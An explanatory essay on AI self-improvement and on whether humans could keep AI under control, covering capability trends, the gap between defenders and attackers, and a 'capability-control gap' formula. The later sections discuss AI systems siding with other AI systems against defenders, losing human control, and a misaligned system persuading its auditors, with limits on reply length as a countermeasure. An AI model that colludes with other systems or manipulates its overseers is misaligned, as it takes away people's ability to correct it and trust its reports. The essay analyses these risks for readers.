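Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in an AI lets it make a further improvement k times as large, and so on. If k is 0.5, the improvements add up to 20 per cent. If k is 0.9, the AI doubles in quality. If k is 1 or more, the process continues until something outside it runs short, such as chips or new ideas. The dispute about an "intelligence explosion" is largely about the size of k, which nobody has measured well.

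AI is doing more of the work. Anthropic says that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In September the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, although it used its own models to judge this. These figures measure effort, which can rise much faster than results. MIT Sloan reports that a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised programmers' activity by as much as 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent.

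Results show less sign of acceleration. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of capability. The best score rose much faster after April 2024 than before, but has since climbed at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year, through the latest data, from September 2026. If AI help were making research much more productive, the score should have begun to rise faster. But progress may also be getting harder, and the score may have risen more slowly without that help.

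*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. The test covered only two cases, and newer models have appeared since. Still, the agents failed in the judgement that separates research from programming, and an AI would need that judgement to improve itself without people.

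### When the defenders have AI too

In most comparisons of humans and AI, the humans have no AI of their own. In a real conflict the defenders would have AI too, so the relevant gap is between the attacker's system and theirs.

The size of that lead depends on how long the defenders take to catch up. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. The UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that this horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months at a success rate of 80 per cent. If everyone moves along the same curve, a party that is m months behind faces a ratio of

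2^(m/4.2).

A developer six months behind trails by a factor of about 2.7 in the length of tasks its AI can finish, and one about 14 months behind trails by a factor of ten. These figures are only a rough guide to the threat, because finishing tasks ten times as long is not the same as being ten times as strong in a fight. They do suggest that a gap of several orders of magnitude would open only if rivals were years behind or one of them suddenly accelerated. Ordinary users are often further behind than rival companies, because a hospital or a small town may take years to replace its software.

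Karnofsky considered the objection that widely available AI would create a balance of power. He thought it a reasonable answer to the fear that one person or company will use AI to defeat the others. It is a much weaker answer if AI systems in general have aims of their own, because the defenders' systems might side with the attacker's systems, or at least not try very hard to stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that anyone who builds a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

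*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to express the contest between AI and its overseers in a formula. It defines a "capability-control gap",

G(t) = C_AI(t) - C_control(t),

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. The paper warns that this alone does not establish that control is inadequate, let alone that there will be a catastrophe. If AI capability rises from 1 to 2 while control rises from 10 to 10.5, control is still far ahead. The reverse also holds, since fairly limited systems can be hard to control when there are enough of them or when they have access to important decisions, as Hugging Face found. But the formula is only a way of organising the question, because nobody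 has a unit in which to measure both quantities.

Defensive AI will mostly have to work through people, who decide whether to believe what it reports and whether to shut another system down. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a system with the wrong aims could use its powers of persuasion on the people who audit it. Auditors could partly guard against this by limiting the system to replies of about 50 words, a minute and a half apart. In the experiment Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the AI under those limits was no more persuasive than a well-coached debater.
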